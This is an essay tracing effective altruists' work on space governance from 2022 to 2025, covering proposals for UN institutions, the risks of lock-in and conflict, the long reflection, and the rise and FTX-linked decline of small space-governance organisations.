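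Moorhouse replied that there was some small chance it would make a difference if people became confident, before transformative AI arrived, that nobody should start settling space immediately afterwards. Anyone certain that it would make no difference should be equally sceptical of other attempts to improve governance or values before AI arrives. This argument shows that work on space governance could have some value, but not that it is as valuable as work on AI, where the stakes are at least as large and the influence is more direct. Moorhouse agreed that the objection might deserve more emphasis near the start of the profile, but in the current version it is still the last of five objections.

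Baumann had already answered this objection in an essay by appealing to durable laws and precedents, but did not claim that space governance mattered more than shaping AI directly. Ezell, who made proposals for the United Nations after the profile appeared, likewise accepted that concrete regulations written before AGI might not matter much, but expected the values of the leading space powers to become very important and some parts of a governance framework to remain.

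In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) used the objection to argue the opposite. They think that AI able to do research could drive a century of technological progress in under a decade, which would bring space settlement much closer. A country or company that reached the resources of the solar system first could turn a brief technological lead into lasting dominance without military action. Missions to other stars might follow soon after, and the first to arrive might keep what they took, because star systems appear easier to defend than to attack. The argument for permanence depends heavily on that last premise, and they know of no standard treatment of it.

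The profile also considers the plan of making superintelligence safe and then leaving the remaining problems to it. It describes this plan as sensible for many problems, but some opportunities in space governance may be gone by then. Treaties take years to negotiate, and superintelligence might not shorten that by much. Rivals may also be willing to share only while neither knows who will win. They would rather have a guaranteed 20 per cent of the world's power and resources than a 20 per cent chance of controlling everything, but once one side has won, the winner no longer has that reason to share.

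MacAskill and Moorhouse's proposals come closer to a pause than anything in the profile. One is an international agreement not to send settlement probes beyond the solar system, at least temporarily or without widespread approval. People could use the time, and superintelligence, to work out how to govern settlement before it began. A new space treaty might also require a high degree of international consensus for any mission beyond the solar system. MacAskill and Moorhouse think governments might not object to such a clause because space lawyers currently pay the issue little attention. Restrictions on resources within the solar system could be temporary, or could apply only once the space economy had grown to 1 per cent of the size of Earth's.

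This is a stronger answer than Moorhouse gave in 2022, since a temporary rule does not have to last for centuries. But it must hold when one state or company may be pulling far ahead of everyone who might enforce it. The opportunity to write such a rule is also uncertain. In 2022 Moorhouse hoped that a major treaty might emerge from a UN summit planned for 2023 or from later conferences. By 2025 MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new agreements by around 2027, based mostly on personal correspondence with senior international civil servants.

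Moorhouse, now at Forethought, has since written that the main case for studying space does not rest on binding treaties, because people should not expect them to hold. Other reasons to study it include the possible importance of orbital data centres to AI development and the role of observation satellites in keeping the peace. Moorhouse thinks some policies could work without treaties, but does not think space governance should be effective altruism's next big cause.

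## Proposed institutions and new organisations, 2022 to 2024

In May 2022, the day after Moorhouse's profile appeared on the Forum, Carson Ezell posted ideas for the UN's "Summit of the Future", about which Moorhouse had been somewhat hopeful. The UN Secretary-General had called for the summit in a 2021 report, *Our Common Agenda*, which proposed a dialogue on outer space. The report said that existing rules gave too little guidance on space traffic, permanent settlements and resource management. It also paid unusual attention to future generations, so Ezell thought longtermist proposals might be considered.

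### Ezell's plan for the United Nations

Ezell compared three issues by importance, tractability and neglectedness. Debris is important because of Kessler syndrome, a chain reaction in which each collision creates fragments that cause more collisions. At the time, forecasters on the website Metaculus put the chance of this happening by 2050 at 17 per cent. The problem is tractable because everyone who uses space would gain from cleaner orbits, but many people already work on it. Weapons in space are also important and well studied, but Ezell saw little chance of progress at the UN. The United States had repeatedly blocked a treaty proposed by China and Russia, and a European code of conduct had failed partly because its drafters consulted too few others.

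Ezell put settlement and resource use first, rating them highly on all three criteria. Lawyers were still arguing about whether companies could legally mine in space, and few people were asking what rules should apply if they could. Ezell, who claimed no legal expertise, assumed that most countries would come to accept such mining.

This nearly reverses Moorhouse's view that arms control and debris offered the clearest chance of progress. The high rating for tractability is also hard to defend if it refers to writing rules. Ezell admitted that it is difficult to propose concrete regulations for activities that do not yet exist, and that many of the necessary rules will not become clear for decades. Setting up institutions that can write the rules later may be more tractable.

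Ezell proposed adaptive governance, in which institutions monitor their field and revise their own rules as technology and knowledge change. A committee of experts might forecast challenges in space every ten years. Other bodies would monitor the Moon and planets and periodically assess how human activity affected them. Ezell also wanted a risk assessment before any attempt to make another planet's atmosphere breathable, because a mistake could permanently prevent people from settling there.

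An institution that can correct itself avoids much of the danger that early rules will lock in mistakes. But it needs good information and the power to act on it, and a report every ten years would be slow when the number of satellites can more than double in about three years. The power to act is harder to obtain. The UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space (COPUOS), the main forum for civil space rules, decides by consensus, so one member can block a revision. Ezell identified two further problems. The Conference on Disarmament and the International Telecommunication Union make other space rules, and a company that dislikes its government's rules can move to a more lenient country. Ezell suggested that states might share responsibility for private companies.

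The summit met in September 2024, a year later than planned. Governments adopted the Pact for the Future on 22 September. In it they reaffirmed the Outer Space Treaty, agreed to discuss new frameworks for traffic, debris and resources through COPUOS, and invited companies and civil society to contribute. Resource use, one of Ezell's two priorities, was included only as a subject for discussion. The passage on space did not address permanent settlement or create a system of forecasts, monitoring or impact assessments. There is little reason to credit effective altruists with the mention of resources, since the Secretary-General had raised the subject before Ezell wrote.

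Ezell did not expect the space talks to be the most valuable part of the summit. Ezell thought the summit's plans for responding to global emergencies and for a declaration on future generations deserved more attention, because they could address many more kinds of risk.

### Eight proposals for three eras

Ezell developed these ideas in a longer report, *Space governance: Risks, frameworks, and futures* (2022), which divides the problem into three eras. In the present "New Space Era", institutions are struggling to adopt and enforce rules. An "In-Space Economy Era" follows, and then a "Transformative Technologies Era", in which transformative AI in particular makes much larger catastrophes and s-risks possible. Ezell wants institutions that can grow from one era to the next. The order of the eras is uncertain, because transformative AI may well arrive before there is much of an economy in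 space. Institutions would then have no middle period in which to gain experience.

The report makes four proposals for the present system. Shared infrastructure, such as a landing pad or communications relay on the Moon, would give rival states and companies facilities they all depend on. Horizon scanning, such as the ten-yearly forecast, is a systematic search for new technologies and risks. A conflict-resolution mechanism would give two operators who want the same patch of lunar ice somewhere to take their dispute. A verification agency would check whether states keep their promises, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites.

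People with no connection to effective altruism have identified similar gaps. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Securing Space* (2025) concludes that no multilateral body can manage space traffic alone. In a policy brief for the United Nations University, Mahns favours binding rules on debris within a modernised Outer Space Treaty. *Space Sustainability* (October 2026) still called for bodies that could monitor and enforce rules. This suggests that Ezell had identified real problems, but also that the near-term half of the programme was not especially neglected.

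The other four proposals are more distinctively longtermist. Adaptive forums would be standing meetings whose participants could keep revising their rules. Sandler (2025), in *Governing Outer Space*, has since proposed something similar for the near term, a conference of the parties to the Outer Space Treaty. Climate treaties already have such conferences, where member states meet regularly to review and add to their agreements. A communication network would presumably keep distant settlements in touch so they could keep coordinating. Moral circle expansion means getting people to give moral consideration to more kinds of beings, such as animals or digital minds.

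A values handshake is a bargain in which parties with different goals agree to pursue a mixture of them instead of fighting. Suppose two powers are competing for the resources of a star system, and one has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war that would destroy a third of those resources. On average, fighting would get the stronger side 40 per cent of the original resources and the weaker side about 27 per cent. If they instead split the resources 60 to 40 without fighting, both would get much more.

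The bargain would be hard to keep. If the stronger side's chance of winning later rose to 95 per cent, it could expect to get about 63 per cent of the resources by going to war, slightly more than its agreed share. It would then have a reason to break the agreement, unless the two sides had made that impossible at the start. The handshake therefore depends on something like the verification agency, with enforcement powers that inspectorates on Earth rarely have.

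### What bad governance could lead to

During a summer research programme in 2022, Yannick Muehlhaeuser wrote a list of what could go wrong in space without good institutions, and posted it in July 2023. The risks range from overuse of the ice at the Moon's poles to a disastrous encounter with aliens, but three are most relevant to what kind of institution to build.

One is irreversible expansion. Somebody might launch self-replicating probes or seed other planets with life, and humanity might later decide this was a mistake. Like Moorhouse, Muehlhaeuser wants a long period of reflection before any such step, or a more reversible way of taking it.

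Totalitarian control is another risk. No regime has ruled the whole Earth, but one that controlled the space around the planet would probably have a decisive advantage over any power confined to the ground. It could then write the rules for space to keep itself in charge. Muehlhaeuser thought space settlement might still make worldwide tyranny less likely overall, since people spread over many worlds could be harder to rule.

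Muehlhaeuser also feared permanent military confrontation. Rivals who can exchange messages only slowly may not trust one another, and if attacking is easier than defending, each has a reason to strike first. Even without a war, they might spend most of their resources on defence or on racing to claim territory. MacAskill and Moorhouse later took the view that star systems are easier to defend than to attack. If they are right, a first strike would be less tempting, but a tyranny would also be harder to dislodge.

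Measures against one of these risks can make another worse. Muehlhaeuser wanted an order that could enforce certain rules everywhere people lived, including bans on deliberately causing mass suffering and on launching dangerous self-replicating devices. An authority strong enough to do that would be well placed to become the totalitarian power listed among these risks, but under a weaker one, settlers would have to rely on their own weapons.

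In a companion post a week later, Muehlhaeuser found the same problem in the long reflection. The pause would have to include negotiations over how to expand into space as well as moral philosophy. To keep humanity's options open, governments might have to take measures that themselves risked value lock-in.

The economist Robin Hanson considers the long reflection much less workable than that. In passages reproduced in *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, he argues that irreversible change is common, because many small choices by people who influence one another add up within decades to changes that would be extremely hard to undo. He thinks preventing this for centuries would take far stronger and more intrusive coordination than preventing a nuclear war or a pandemic. Larks (2022), in *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation*, adds that restricting physical progress could weaken the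 reasoning and moral progress that the pause is meant to allow.

Both objections are strongest against a pause that tries to stop all of society from changing. A ban on launches to other stars would leave people free to change almost everything else, and a large launch would be hard to hide. But even a narrow ban would have to last a long time. If ten governments or companies could launch probes, and each independently had a 1 per cent chance per decade of breaking the ban, the chance that all ten would comply would be about 37 per cent over a century and about 0.004 per cent over a thousand years. For the ban to have an even chance of lasting a thousand years, each one's chance of breaking it would have to be less than 0.07 per cent per decade. Voluntary restraint is unlikely to be that reliable, so such a long ban would need an enforcer, which would bring back the danger of lock-in.

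Few people followed up on these questions. In *Long Reflection Reading List*, Aldred (2024) recommended Muehlhaeuser's discussion of who would oppose a long reflection and how to coordinate one, but found almost nothing on how to govern communities light years apart. Aldred considered this gap less urgent than others because people could work on it during the reflection, unless the reflection turned out to be short or poorly controlled. By then, Muehlhaeuser had dropped a plan for a longer series and published the drafts as they stood.

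### Two organisations and their money

The field seemed to be growing in the summer of 2022, when Muehlhaeuser was drafting the list. That July, Kaleagasi and Zilgalvis announced the Center for Space Governance, a non-profit research organisation. They planned to write a research agenda that built on the 80,000 Hours profile and to recruit fellows for August to October. Some of their team came from a group of effective altruists interested in space, which Moorhouse had brought together earlier that year.

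The Space Futures Initiative followed in September, with Madeleine Chang, Ezell and Olaf Willner as directors. It planned discussion groups and student research at Harvard and MIT, and Muehlhaeuser helped with its research agenda. Effective Thesis, which helps students choose research topics, shared some of the agenda's questions, including how to decide who may use valuable places such as the Moon's south pole and whether monopolies in space could lead to catastrophe. The Initiative also offered students stipends to work on such questions.

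When a reader of the announcement objected that AGI would come first, Ezell suggested that space could serve as a testing ground for AI governance. Both fields may need new kinds of institution, and people could find out whether adaptive governance works in space before relying on it for AI. But the UN took three years to get from the Secretary-General's report to an agreement to hold discussions, and an experiment at that pace may produce results too late to help with AI. Ezell expected most of the Initiative's work to be about life in space after AGI, and the objection applies less to that work.

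Some of the money for this growth came from the Future Fund, the longtermist grant-maker of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. By the middle of 2022, the fund had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. Seven were for space governance and totalled less than $1 million, under 0.8 per cent of the money. "Regrantors", outsiders to whom the fund had given budgets, chose five of the seven, and the other two came from an open call for applications, so none originated with the fund's own staff.

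*FTX grants*, a copy of the fund's public list up to July 2022, includes $85,000 to Konstantinos Konstantinidis for two years of research on nuclear risk, disruptive space technologies and future space weapons. It also includes $820,000 for the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, which works with the UN on existential risks and was one of the Initiative's intended partners. The Initiative is not on the list because it had not yet launched, but Jordan Stone later wrote in a Forum post that FTX funded it.

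The money stopped when FTX collapsed, two months after the Initiative began. Reynolds (2022) reported in *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried's charity FTX Future Fund have quit* that the fund's team resigned on 10 November 2022. Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues told grantees in *The FTX Future Fund team has resigned* that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its promised grants.

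Both organisations survived the collapse in some form, but it is unclear whether either still does research. The Initiative produced its research agenda and lists of books, papers and legal texts. Foresight Institute's *2024 Space Futures & Governance* lists both of the Center's founders as presenters at a workshop in the San Francisco Bay Area. Miller (2024), in *Space Futures and Governance Workshop 2024*, dates the workshop to 20 and 21 September, just before the UN summit opened in New York. A 2025 biography from the Foresight Institute still calls Kaleagasi a founding director of the Center, but this does not show what the Center was doing. The Space Generation Advisory Council's *Future Space Generations*, a project on long-term space policy, cites both organisations as earlier work of the same kind and argues for laying foundations now because space policy can only become more politically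 charged.

### A cause or a specialism

Stone wrote in February 2025 that space governance had been "briefly trendy" in effective altruism. Stone thought that many of the people involved had moved to AI safety or s-risks, and that the loss of FTX's money had contributed to the decline. The EA Forum's index lists 14 posts on the subject from 2022, seven from 2023 and six from 2024, which fits this impression. Muehlhaeuser wrote two of the seven, mostly in 2022. The index lists eight more from the first eleven weeks of 2025, but six of those belong to a series on a different subject, how common spacefaring civilisations are.

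The count cannot show how much of the decline was due to funding. OpenAI released ChatGPT 20 days after the Future Fund's team resigned, and the resulting surge of interest in AI would probably have drawn people away regardless of funding.

Stone still considered space governance important, tractable and neglected, but saw it as a specialism, like international policy, that people can apply to great power conflict, climate change or s-risks. Stone therefore argued that people in the field should spend more time building networks and advising those who work on other causes, and less time defending its rank among causes. This approach would suit a small field whose members keep leaving for AI, since they could take their knowledge with them. But it would leave nobody clearly responsible for questions that belong to no other cause, such as who may launch a probe to another star. Stone presented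 the post as an unrefined draft and admitted changing position while writing it.

The prospective grant-maker who had doubted 80,000 Hours' rating went further than Stone. This practitioner argued that space is a background consideration for most problems, one on which to consult a specialist, and that the main obstacle to better rules is a lack of coordination and enforcement rather than neglect. Everyone in the sector already knows that anti-satellite weapons are a terrible idea, and great powers have tested them anyway. SpaceX's American licence requires it to remove its old Starlink satellites from orbit. If a future government stopped enforcing that condition, the reason would not be a lack of research on debris.

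The practitioner was wrong to say that anti-satellite weapons had been banned since 1966, so there is still a legal gap to close. The United States pledged in April 2022 not to carry out destructive anti-satellite missile tests, and more than thirty countries followed. These pledges are voluntary, and neither Russia nor China has made one, which supports the practitioner's wider argument.

Another commenter agreed that space governance was not the best use of effort overall, but thought that a small share of the movement's resources spent on it could still do a huge amount of good. Whether it could depends on how far neglect can make up for weak enforcement. By 80,000 Hours' headcounts, the long-term questions are so neglected that, for equal stakes, they would have to be about a hundred times less solvable than the field as a whole to lose that advantage. This is conceivable for rules that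 must bind settlers around other stars. The practitioner's own first choice for new research was how large numbers of satellites burning up affect Earth's upper atmosphere, and what that should mean for the rules on disposing of them.
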